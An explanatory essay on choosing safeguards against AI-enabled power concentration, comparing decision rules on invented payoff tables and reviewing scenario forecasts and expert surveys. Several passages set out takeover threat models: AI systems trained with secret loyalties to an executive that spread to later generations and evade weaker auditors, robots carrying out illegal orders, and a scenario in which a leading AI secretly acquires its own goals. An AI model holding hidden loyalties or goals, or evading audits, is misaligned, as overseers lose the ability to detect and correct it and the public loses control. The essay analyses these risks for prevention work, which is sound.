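# Choosing safeguards against AI power concentration under deep uncertainty: robust decisions and hedged portfolios

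## What is a funder choosing between?

AI-enabled power concentration means a small group using artificial intelligence to gain lasting control over decisions that affect everyone else. Even very powerful people have needed many others to cooperate with them. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 workers at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay, and staff can quit or talk to the press. A group that could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems would need far less of this cooperation.

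*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) breaks the extreme case into three parts: AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched, meaning very hard to remove or reverse. Entrenchment separates this problem from ordinary bad government. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, researcher Rose Hadshar pointed out that rival powers conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union. A single global power would have no such rivals. It might also not need its citizens' labour, so striking would give them no leverage, and AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler had died.

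### Three routes to concentrated power

80,000 Hours describes three ways of getting there: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference.

In an AI-enabled power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, traces the danger to three developments. AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader in a way that no human workforce is. They could also have secret loyalties to a particular person or group. And a few people could keep the strongest capabilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy to themselves. In one of Forethought's examples, an army in a stand-off with a rival state replaces soldiers with robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The robots will then carry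 out some illegal orders. The army doesn't have to consist entirely of robots, because a small force can win if the rest stand aside. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967.

Power can also concentrate through economic forces, without anyone seizing it. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI does most of that work, much of the money will go to the owners of the AI instead. A democratic government that collected most of its taxes from a handful of AI companies would no longer have a selfish reason to keep voters healthy, skilled and content, and would have a strong one to keep the companies happy. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which states that rely on oil or mineral revenue answer less to their citizens.

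Epistemic interference is the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an invented company, Apex AI, that wants to merge with a rival, Paradox. The merged firm would control 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems, and the president proposes blocking the merger. When citizens ask their AI advisers about it, the advisers, which mostly come from Apex or Paradox, argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal quietly fails. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration without the other two.

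But that help is likely, because wealth buys political influence, control of a government brings wealth, and a confused public doesn't resist either. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which of the three matters most.

### Three transition scenarios

A transition scenario describes who leads as advanced AI arrives, how fast it arrives, and how widely the systems spread. The routes above are mechanisms that could each operate in more than one scenario. The scenario determines whom a funder should worry about and how long there is to act. Three scenarios cover most of what people in the field fear.

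In the company-led scenario, one company gains a long lead and its leaders abuse it. The lead could come from automating AI research, since each generation of systems would then speed up work on the next. Forethought describes how secret loyalty might then spread. The chief executive replaces research staff with AI systems that obey him and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to later ones, some of which eventually run military equipment. Outside auditors, working with weaker AI, find nothing. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says it is "an all-too-plausible possibility" that a chief executive could effectively become dictator of the world.

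In the government-led scenario, a country's executive branch controls a centralised AI programme that may have been lawful when it began. National security is the obvious justification, and Forethought reports that a US congressional commission has already called for a Manhattan Project for AI. In Forethought's illustration, the president and a few senior officials keep the best hacking tools for themselves while robots gradually replace soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the army's systems, disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law, and disbands the legislature.

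In the gradual scenario, most people lose their economic and political leverage without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Labour has received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of output. As AI takes over the work, firms and governments that keep people involved fall behind those that do not, and votes, strikes and boycotts lose their force. Hadshar described to Qureshi how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but the parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems from big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever promises the best handouts. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

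Kulveit and colleagues also worry that every human could lose power to AI systems. That outcome falls outside AI-enabled power concentration as defined here, although the early stages of the two could look identical.

Three scenarios are a simplification. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) instead sorts power-concentration crises by whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has legitimate authority to use the AI in that way, and whether a human approves the decisive action or the AI takes it alone, which gives eight cases. A crisis may also move from one scenario to another. In the Apex story, a funder who planned only for the company's breakthrough in 2029 would have missed most of what follows. A government council consolidates all US AI development, and by 2035 influence has slowly accumulated among executives who could seize control outright but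 no longer need to.

### Safeguards and their payoffs

A safeguard is any measure (law, company policy, technical tool, institution) meant to prevent power concentration or entrenchment. 80,000 Hours, Forethought and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a funder's 2026 call for grant applications, propose overlapping lists. The main kinds are:

- Rules of behaviour for AI systems, including training them to follow the law and to refuse to help with a power grab.
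- Audits that search a model, its training data and its code for secret loyalties.
- Security inside AI companies, strong enough to stop their own executives from tampering with a model.
- Transparency about what the best systems can do, who uses them and with how much computing power.
- Legal protection for whistleblowers in companies and government.
- Shared access to the strongest AI, so that legislators, auditors and, where it is safe, the public have it too.
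- Government oversight of the leading AI companies.
- Limits on government use of AI, such as buying military systems from several suppliers and dividing command over them.
- Restrictions on AI-enabled mass surveillance.
- Data centres spread across several democracies.
- Economic institutions, including taxes and redistribution, that could preserve ordinary people's bargaining power.
- AI tools that help citizens, journalists and judges reason and coordinate.
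- Research, monitoring and training for a field that has little of any of them.

To compare such different things a funder needs a common measure. A payoff is the good that a safeguard does in one scenario, compared with how that scenario would have gone without the grant. The simplest version counts only the change in the chance of the bad outcome:

*payoff = chance of concentration without the grant − chance of concentration with it*

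Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company-led transition has a 30% chance of ending in concentrated power, and that a programme of loyalty audits would cut this to 24%. The payoff of the audits in that scenario is 6 percentage points. In the gradual scenario, the same programme might achieve almost nothing, because nobody has planted a loyalty for the auditors to find. These figures don't depend on how likely each scenario is, which the funder considers afterwards, if at all.

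A grant's value depends on what would happen without it. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users shift power, notes that Anthropic's policy already prohibits assisting the illegitimate concentration of power. Paying someone to persuade Anthropic to adopt such a rule would therefore achieve almost nothing, but paying them to find out whether its models follow the rule might achieve a good deal.

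Payoffs differ between scenarios because each safeguard hinders particular actors at particular times. Dividing command over military robots helps when a head of state would otherwise control all of them, but does little about a company that secretly manufactures its own. Redistribution could preserve people's leverage over decades, but a coup might be over before redistribution had any effect. 80,000 Hours also warns that power-seeking people in authority might remove the safeguards that get in their way. A disclosure rule that binds a company may not bind the government that wrote it. Some payoffs may be negative, since government oversight that restrains a company's leaders could make it easier for officials to seize power.

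### Deep uncertainty

If the payoffs were known and everyone agreed on the probability of each scenario, a funder could calculate the best choice. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces this ordinary kind of risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn, but it has long records of how many do, so it can set a premium. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to results. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short introduction from the US policy research institute RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes to this definition.

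All of this applies to AI power concentration. Longview Philanthropy says it lacks "detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold". There are no past AI transitions in which to count how often a company or a government ended up with the most power. Some people still estimate probabilities, but two careful people may give very different numbers and have no record to show whose is closer.

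The model is also uncertain. Whether audits work depends on whether auditors can detect secret loyalties in AI systems far more sophisticated than their own, and on how much access companies give them. Forethought treats both as open questions. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual scenario.

Hadshar describes a split over values in *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, the forum post announcing her guide. Some people worry mostly about one person or a very few ending up in charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands with unchecked power. The two groups could agree on every forecast and still assign different payoffs to the same grant. The simple formula above doesn't capture this difference because it counts a lone dictator and a broad oligarchy as equally bad.

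More research would narrow some of these gaps, but very little has been done so far. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to reduce the risk, fewer of them full-time, and wrote, "We don't know yet what works, because so few people have tried anything." A more recent survey of the field, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, puts the full-time number at perhaps a dozen. These are rough counts by people inside a small community, and they leave out the much larger number who work on courts, elections and competition law without thinking about AI. Still, a funder cannot look up the success rate of loyalty audits as a health charity can for a vaccine, so any payoff it estimates today is a judgement based on some reasoning and almost no measurement.

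The funder has to choose anyway, since funding nothing is also a choice. One approach is to pay for whatever helps in every scenario, even if it isn't the best option in any of them. Hadshar suggests transparency about who is using which AI capabilities with how much computing power, which would help against a scheming executive, an overreaching president or a slow drift towards concentrated power. The other approach is to decide which scenario is most likely and concentrate on the safeguards that would help most in it. Hadshar observes that people in the field often work on measures that help against only one kind of threat. She allows that this may be fine if the threats are about equally important and the work covers them all. But one threat may be much more important than the others, in which case some of that effort is misdirected, and nobody can currently say with confidence which part.

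## What do the main decision rules recommend from the same table?

A decision rule selects an option based on each option's payoff in every scenario. Decision theorists have proposed several rules because nobody has found an uncontroversial way to compare an option that does very well in one scenario with an option that does fairly well in all of them. Even in a small example, the rules can select different options.

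Suppose a funder can make one grant and has four candidates that cost the same. The table gives invented payoffs, in percentage points of risk removed.

| Grant | Company-led | Government-led | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Government oversight of AI companies | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| B. Limits on government use of AI | −1 | 9 | 1 |
| C. AI tools and access for legislatures, courts and press | 5 | 4 | 2 |
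| D. Whistleblower protection and disclosure | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Oversight (A) helps a lot against a company's leaders but strengthens officials, which explains its −4. Limits on government (B) do roughly the reverse. AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press (C) help them resist either threat. Whistleblower protection (D) helps modestly and equally in every scenario.

The funder should check for dominated options before applying any rule. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, reports a consensus that nobody should choose a dominated option, and says the hard part is choosing among the rest. None of the four options here is dominated, because A, B and D each do best in one scenario, and C beats each of the others in at least one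 scenario.

### Expected value

Write w(c, s) for the payoff of option c in scenario s, and p(s) for the probability of that scenario. Then:

*expected value of c = the sum, over all scenarios s, of p(s) × w(c, s)*

A funder who thinks the company-led scenario 60% likely, and the other two 20% each, gets:

- A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = 5.4
- B: 0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4
- C: 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.2
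- D: 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.0

So the funder chooses oversight. But where did the 60% come from? If it is little better than a guess, it helps to ask how far it could move before the answer changed. Let p be the probability of the company-led scenario, and let the other two share the remainder equally, so that each has (1 − p)/2. The expected values become:

- A: 10p − 3(1 − p)/2 = 11.5p − 1.5
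- B: −p + 10(1 − p)/2 = 5 − 6p
- C: 5p + 6(1 − p)/2 = 3 + 2p
- D: 3

B and C tie when 5 − 6p = 3 + 2p, which gives p = 25%. C and A tie when 3 + 2p = 11.5p − 1.5, which gives p = 4.5/9.5, or about 47%. B is therefore best below 25%, C between 25% and 47%, and A above 47%. D is never best along this line.

These thresholds are more useful than the 60% estimate. Advisers who put the company-led scenario at 55% and 90% should both fund oversight, so the funder needn't settle their disagreement. Advisers at 40% and 55% should fund different things even though their estimates are closer, so theirs is the disagreement worth paying forecasters to resolve. The expected values also show how much a mistake would matter. At 50%, A is worth 4.25 and C is worth 4, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. A mistake matters much more if the funder relies on the 60% estimate and a better-informed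 judge would have said 20%, because that judge would value A at only 0.8 and B at 3.8.

A bare point estimate encourages what Manski calls "incredible certitude", exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. He blames incentives, since both scientists and the public reward strong, simple conclusions. One variety is "dueling certitudes", where experts start from different assumptions and give precise but contradictory answers. A threshold lets the funder act without deciding which expert is right.

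The thresholds do contain an assumption, which is that the other two scenarios share the remainder equally. Fix the company-led scenario at 40%. If the government-led scenario gets the other 60%, B is best, with an expected value of 5.0. If the gradual scenario gets it, A is best, with 4.6. Only when they split it does C win. Writing p, q and r for the probabilities of the company-led, government-led and gradual scenarios, A beats C when:

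*5p > 8q + r*

Each point of probability on a government takeover therefore counts eight times as much against oversight as a point on gradual disempowerment. A funder's choice between A and C should depend mainly on how likely a company takeover is compared with a government one.

When the probability of the government-led scenario varies and the company-led and gradual scenarios share the rest, A is best below 20%, C between 20% and about 41%, and B above that. When the probability of the gradual scenario varies and the two takeover scenarios share the rest, C is best below 60% and D above it.

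### Equal weighting

A funder with no idea of the probabilities might give every scenario the same weight. Under this rule, usually credited to the mathematician Laplace, the funder chooses the option with the highest average. That is C, at 3.7, compared with 3.0 for B and D and 2.3 for A.

Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because it assigns probabilities through the choice of scenarios. Suppose an analyst splits the government-led scenario in two, one with an elected president in charge and one with a general, and every grant has the same payoff in both. Government takeover now carries half the total weight instead of a third, even though nothing about the world has changed. B's average rises to 4.5 while C's is 3.75, so the funder switches to limits on government. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision criteria, illustrates the absurdity with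 an investor who changes an investment on learning that there is no life on Mars.

### Maximin

Maximin needs no probabilities. The funder finds the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest:

*choose the c with the highest value of: min over s of w(c, s)*

The maximin rule selects the option with the highest worst payoff. The worst payoffs are −4 for A, −1 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D, so it selects D. The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in 1950. He thought it reasonable when a decision maker does not know the probabilities or when none exist, as Manski recounts in *Econometrics for Decision Making* (2019).

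Critics usually complain that maximin is far too cautious. It selects D over C here because of a single point in the gradual scenario, and it would still do so if C's payoffs were 50 against a company takeover and 40 against a government one. The funder would then give up large gains in two scenarios for one point in the third. Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, called the rule "ultrapessimistic". He also noticed that it can leave people unmoved by evidence. Manski confirms this for randomised trials of medical treatments, where the maximin choice is the same whatever the trial data are. A funder could have the same problem if it paid for a pilot of C and nineteen out of twenty legislatures used their new AI tools well. Unless the pilot ruled out the bad case altogether, C's worst payoff would still be 2 and maximin would still select D.

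Maximin also gives different answers depending on whether the funder looks at improvements or final outcomes. The table shows improvements. Suppose that without any grant the chance of concentrated power would be 70% in the company-led scenario, 35% in the government-led one and 40% in the gradual one (also invented). After the grant, the highest chance in any scenario would be 60% with A, 71% with B, 65% with C and 67% with D, all in the company-led scenario. A is now the maximin choice, even though the grants have the same effects as before.

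*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives a more practical version. A planner deciding how many power stations Britain needs might consider a future in which homes heat with hydrogen. The cost of building the hydrogen network could make that future the worst one for every decision. A planner using minimax would then choose the number of power stations that costs least in that future, even though the network would cost the same however many were built.

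### Minimax regret

Savage's alternative, from 1951, removes this problem by judging each option against the best one available in the same scenario. Regret is the shortfall:

*regret of c in s = (the highest payoff of any option in s) − w(c, s)*

The funder finds each option's largest regret across the scenarios and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

*choose the c with the lowest value of: max over s of the regret of c in s*

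The highest payoffs in the three scenarios are 10, 9 and 3. Subtracting each payoff from the highest in its column gives:

| Grant | Company-led | Government-led | Gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 13 | 2 | 13 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Minimax regret picks C, even though C is not the best option in any scenario, because it is the only grant that scores within 5 points of the best option in every scenario.

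Manski values regret as a measure of how much worse a decision is because the decision maker did not know the true scenario, which need not involve any feeling of regret. People often confuse minimax regret with maximin, and the two rules always agree when the best achievable payoff is the same in every scenario. Here it varies from 10 to 3. Almost none of the options does much about gradual disempowerment, so a poor result there adds little regret, whereas that column determined the maximin choice. Switching from improvements to outcomes also leaves regret unchanged, because a fixed amount added to a whole column cancels when each payoff is subtracted from the column's best.

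Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when they minimised the worst cost and 0.329 when they minimised the worst regret. The advantage of minimising regret is small, and it may not hold for real grants, which aren't random draws.

A funder can also combine these rules with partial knowledge of the probabilities. Suppose its advisers agree only that the company-led scenario is between 30% and 60% likely, with the other two scenarios sharing the rest. Over that range, the expected value of A runs from 1.95 to 5.4 and that of C from 3.6 to 4.2. B can fall to 1.4, and D stays at 3. C has the highest guaranteed expected value and the smallest maximum regret, because its expected value is never more than 1.2 below that of the best option, while A's can be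 1.65 below.

### Hurwicz's weighted rule

If looking only at the worst case is too gloomy, the funder could look at the best case too. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces this idea to short notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1951. The funder picks a number α between 0 and 1 to express its optimism and scores each option:

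*score of c = α × (best payoff of c) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of c)*

The Hurwicz rule scores each grant by giving its best outcome a weight of α and its worst a weight of 1 − α, so at α = 0 it is the same as maximin. At α = 0.5 the scores are 3 for A, 4 for B, 3.5 for C and 3 for D. The rule therefore recommends B, which means each of the four grants has now been recommended by at least one rule. As α rises, the recommendation changes from D to C at 1/3, from C to B at 3/7 and from B to A at 3/4. A funder cannot determine from the table which α to use.

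The score also ignores everything between the best and worst payoffs. If A's payoff in the gradual scenario rose from 1 to 9, its score would not change. Gaspars-Wieloch finds that the rule can give quite illogical results and proposes combining it with equal weighting. Hurwicz had a serious reason for accepting this limitation, however. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* describes a theorem he proved with Kenneth Arrow. It shows that, under some technical assumptions, any rule that meets several plausible conditions for choosing in complete ignorance must depend only on each option's best and worst consequences. Equal weighting and minimax regret each violate at least one of those conditions.

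### The menu problem

The main formal objection to minimax regret comes from the condition it violates. Suppose someone proposes option E, which merges the leading AI companies into one national corporation that pays every citizen a dividend, with payoffs of −10 / −10 / 12. The dividend protects ordinary people's income in the gradual scenario, but in the other two the merger gives a would-be dictator control of all the leading AI companies at once. E has the highest expected value only if the gradual scenario is more than 59% likely, and most funders would refuse it even then.

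The funder duly rejects E, but its presence has raised the highest payoff in the gradual column from 3 to 12, and with it everyone else's regret:

| Grant | Company-led | Government-led | Gradual | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| E | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 |

The choice moves from C to D. Nobody has learned anything new about either of them.

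The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He felt that a reasonable rule would not let "the presence of an undesirable strategy" affect the choice among the others. Decision theorists call this principle independence of irrelevant alternatives, and recent work such as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) treats it as common knowledge that minimax regret violates it. Minimax regret can also rank options in a circle. For example, three grants might score 0 / 1 / 3, 1 / 3 / 0 and 3 / 0 / 1 across the same three scenarios. If we compare them in pairs and prefer the grant with the smaller maximum regret, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

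Anderson and Zachary prove that any option with the strictly best payoff in some scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable extra option. In the original table, this applies to A, B and D. Adding E made D the minimax-regret choice. An extra option with payoffs of 20 / −10 / −10 would do the same for A, and one with payoffs of −10 / 20 / −10 would do it for B. They warn that when firms compete for funding, this leaves the process open to gaming. A charity that works on whistleblower protection would benefit from a rival's very ambitious proposal on gradual disempowerment, and might encourage one. E's payoff in the gradual scenario only has to exceed 9 for D to overtake C.

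Changing how the rule combines regrets doesn't fix this. Anderson and Zachary show that any rule that combines regrets in an ordinary way and satisfies independence must be equivalent to expected value under some set of probabilities. So a funder who insists on independence and still wants to use regrets ends up relying on probabilities again. Whether a philanthropist should accept that is partly a moral question.

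Manski gives the objection less weight, noting that Chernoff reported a feeling and gave no argument for it. In Manski's view, what matters is whether the violation makes anyone worse off, and it never forces a decision maker to choose a dominated option. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that such principles cannot be judged without considering the context of the choice. This is a fair defence against the charge that the rule is irrational, but it is less reassuring to a funder that has just changed its grant because of a proposal it rejected, since C and D are both undominated and only one can be the better use of the money.

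In practice, the funder can restrict the menu to serious options before calculating any regrets. *Maximin Safety* (2015), which compares minimax regret with a related rule, notes that adding a dominated option never changes the minimax-regret choice, because it cannot raise the highest payoff in any scenario. E is not dominated, so the funder needs another reason to exclude it, such as a limit on harm. A limit of −5 would remove E and keep the original four options. A stricter limit of −3 would also remove A, and a ban on any harm would leave only C and D. C is the minimax-regret choice in all three cases. The funder should set the limit before seeing the proposals, because otherwise it could steer the result by choosing which options count as serious.

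Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median payoff in each scenario instead of the best. A single extreme payoff estimate then has much less effect, and raising E's 12 to 1,200 would make no difference. But adding E still changes the result on this table, from a win for C to a tie between C and D.

Or the funder can report regret alongside the other measures and use judgement:

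| Grant | Expected value at 60/20/20 | Equal weighting | Worst payoff | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 2.3 | −4 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 1.4 | 3.0 | −1 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

C ranks first or second on every measure, and it loses first place by one point when E is added. A funder who considers all of C's results would have little reason to abandon it. This assumes that the money must go to a single grant, though funders can often divide it.

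### The choice of scenarios

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but the funder still has to decide which scenarios to include, and that choice can change the recommendation. C still wins if the gradual scenario is dropped from the original table. Without the government-led takeover scenario, however, A's largest regret falls from 13 to 2 and A wins. Without the company-led takeover scenario, B wins.

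Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret to decide how much generating capacity the country should secure. Its 2015 analysis considered 19 scenarios. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined its answer of 47.8 gigawatts, and that the other 17 could have changed without affecting it, so long as none became more extreme than those two. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves that two scenarios always suffice to determine the answer when the decision is how much of one thing to buy and the costs are convex, meaning that each further step away from the ideal amount costs at least as much as the last. More scenarios can matter when choosing among separate grants, but adding a far-fetched scenario may still affect the result more than carefully estimating a plausible one.

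None of these rules can account for a scenario that nobody has thought of. Manski acknowledges that decision theory applies only to a list of known possibilities.

### When the payoffs are guesses

Every rule so far has taken the twelve payoffs as given. In reality they would be rough estimates, and small errors are enough to change the choices:

- Expected value at 60/20/20 switches from A to C if A's payoff in the company-led scenario is below 8 instead of 10.
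- Maximin switches from D to C if D's payoff in the gradual scenario is below 2 instead of 3.
- Minimax regret switches from C to D if C's payoff in the company-led scenario is below 3 instead of 5.

Nobody can estimate the effect of whistleblower protection on the chance of a dictatorship to within two percentage points.

When people make rough estimates for several grants, the highest estimate is often highest partly because it is too high. A's 10 is the largest number in the table, so it is the most suspect. If it is an overestimate, it directly inflates A's expected value. It also makes B, C and D look worse than they are under minimax regret, because their regret in the company-led column is measured against A's 10.

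Maximin has the opposite weakness. It favours options with no known way of doing harm, and an option may have none because nobody has looked. D's identical 3s might mean that disclosure is a dependable safeguard, or that the analyst didn't know how it would work in each scenario and entered the same moderate score throughout. A's −4 is there because someone considered how a government might abuse oversight. A funder who applied maximin to such a table would penalise A for having been analysed more carefully.

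The best defence is to apply the threshold method to the payoffs as well as the probabilities. The funder can ask whether oversight is worth more than 8 points against a company takeover, rather than exactly 10, and have somebody other than the applicant answer. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, extra precision in the expected value is meaningless, and the money might be better spent on finding out what oversight does.

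## How well can anyone tell which transition is coming?

A funder that trusted its scenario probabilities could use expected value and ignore the other decision rules. In the four-grant example, it would mainly need to know how much more likely a company takeover is than a government takeover. Governments and researchers have published a lot about how capable AI will become and when, but far less about who will control it.

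### Five worlds for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways the world might look in 2030, so officials can test their policies against each.

| World | AI progress | Who controls the leading systems | Open or public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows after 2028 | US developers, narrowly ahead | Open models have narrowed the gap |
| Open Frontier | Slows after 2028 | Many companies and countries | Open models are nearly as good |
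| Augmented Growth | Continues | Several US companies | Open models have partly caught up |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Two US companies | Open models are about 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | A partnership of the US government and leading companies | The public gets systems about 6 months behind |

In Slow Burn, AI takes over some junior work and changes less than people expected. In Open Frontier, businesses, criminals and hostile states all adopt cheap models that anyone can download. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most AI work, and unemployment stays stable. In the Transformation Economy, firms automate so many office jobs that only half of the displaced workers find new ones. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, and the leading system has secretly acquired its own goals. The US government uses this AI first,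 close allies get limited access months later, and the public gets it months after that.

These worlds don't match the three transition scenarios one to one, so a funder who knew which world was coming might still not know whom to guard against. The Transformation Economy fits both the company-led and the gradual scenario, since two firms hold nearly the whole market and human managers overrule their AI systems less and less. The Government Office for Science adds that the US could nationalise those firms in the 2030s, which would move power to the government. Take-Off looks government-led, but company leaders are part of the partnership, and it is unclear from the story which partner would win a conflict.

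The office doesn't estimate how likely each world is, and a funder shouldn't assume that each has a 20% chance. For the first version, in 2023, analysts combined extreme outcomes for five uncertainties into 32 possible worlds and discarded the incoherent ones. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 and picked the five they found most diverse and informative, which may not be the five most probable.

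### Speed and the size of the lead

Speed is the best-measured feature. The Government Office for Science cites data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The office warns that success at well-defined software tasks doesn't imply the same autonomy elsewhere.

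Even so, the trend is strong enough to count against some scenarios. CFG, a European think tank, sorts its five scenarios by the speed of progress and by how few developers lead. In the Plateau scenario, the models of 2026 still make basic reasoning errors because developers have run short of data. Progress hasn't stalled yet, though it could still slow after 2028, as it does in the Slow Burn scenario.

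The faster AI progresses, the more a lead of a given number of months matters. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every three months, a rival six months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's, and a rival 18 months behind can handle tasks 1/64 as long. If it doubled every month, a rival only six months behind would be limited to tasks 1/64 as long. So the public in Take-Off might be as far behind in capability as the users of open models in the Transformation Economy, although the delay is a third as long. A funder who tracks only the number of months could conclude that power was spreading when it was becoming more concentrated.

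It is much harder to say whether the change will be abrupt. AI systems do a large part of AI research in both the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. Shortages of computing power and good data make each further gain harder in the Transformation Economy, while progress keeps accelerating in Take-Off. The two scenarios diverge only around 2029, so today's trend is consistent with both.

### Company, executive or military?

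In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the host asked Davidson how likely the different routes to a takeover were relative to one another. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, answered mostly by country. He considers the risk very large in China and Russia because their leaders already have so much power. For the United States he guessed 10%, a figure he called "very made up".

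His reasoning shows how uncertain his estimate is. He supposed that a coup requires about two steps, each less likely than not. Someone powerful has to decide to do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and the plan has to work. At 40% each, the two steps give 16%, which he treated as roughly 10%. He then wondered whether to add the company and executive routes together. If each had a 16% chance and only one could happen, the total would be 32%, so the estimate could triple without any new evidence.

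Davidson considers an executive coup more likely than a military one, even before accounting for AI. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, but Venezuela's elected government gradually removed the checks on its own power after decades of healthy democracy, and Hungary has moved in the same direction. He also thinks AI makes an executive coup more plausible. Both kinds of coup belong to the government-led scenario. This ranking may not hold once robots replace soldiers who might refuse to take part.

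A company coup has no comparable record, and Davidson sees a serious technical obstacle to one. A company's main AI model probably wouldn't control drones and robots directly. Hundreds of specialised systems would, and the secret loyalty would have to spread to enough of them without military contractors or security staff noticing. He told AXRP that this might turn out to be impossible. He didn't say that a company coup was less likely than an executive one.

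In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Davidson put the US risk at about 10% over the next 30 years, compared with about 2% if existing political trends continued without AI. He named companies and the executive as the main threats, because the US barely constrains its AI companies and constrains its president poorly. He did not estimate the two risks separately.

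### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much larger group, 272 experts, in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks from AI, each judging the severity of risks in their own field.

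On average, they gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 11%. Of all the experts, 23.5% included power centralization among the three risks that worried them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). Concern about the problem extends well beyond the few dozen people who work on it.

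The experts were rating something much broader than AI-enabled power concentration, so the 18% doesn't give funders the missing probability. The study's definition covers any concentration of power and resources through AI that leads to greater inequality. Either a loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of a year's world output, or irreversible authoritarian rule was enough to count as catastrophic. An expert who feared expensive monopolies could therefore have given the same answer as one who feared a dictator. The figure may also leave out some of the gradual scenario, because inequality and unemployment were rated as a separate risk.

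Saeri and colleagues give a range of 12.1% to 24.8% around the 18% average. The range describes how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, but the whole field could still be wrong in the same direction. They call the figures a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The drop from 18% to 11% doesn't measure the effect of any particular safeguard, because they deliberately kept their description of the measures brief and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

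### Why the forecasts cannot be averaged

Davidson's 10% covers 30 years. At a constant rate, that would be about 1.7% every five years, a tenth of the experts' 18%. This comparison is artificial, because Davidson expects the danger to peak and then pass. Both estimates could also be right, since Davidson's is for a coup in a single country and the experts' is for harmful concentration of power anywhere in the world, so averaging them would not give the probability of either outcome.

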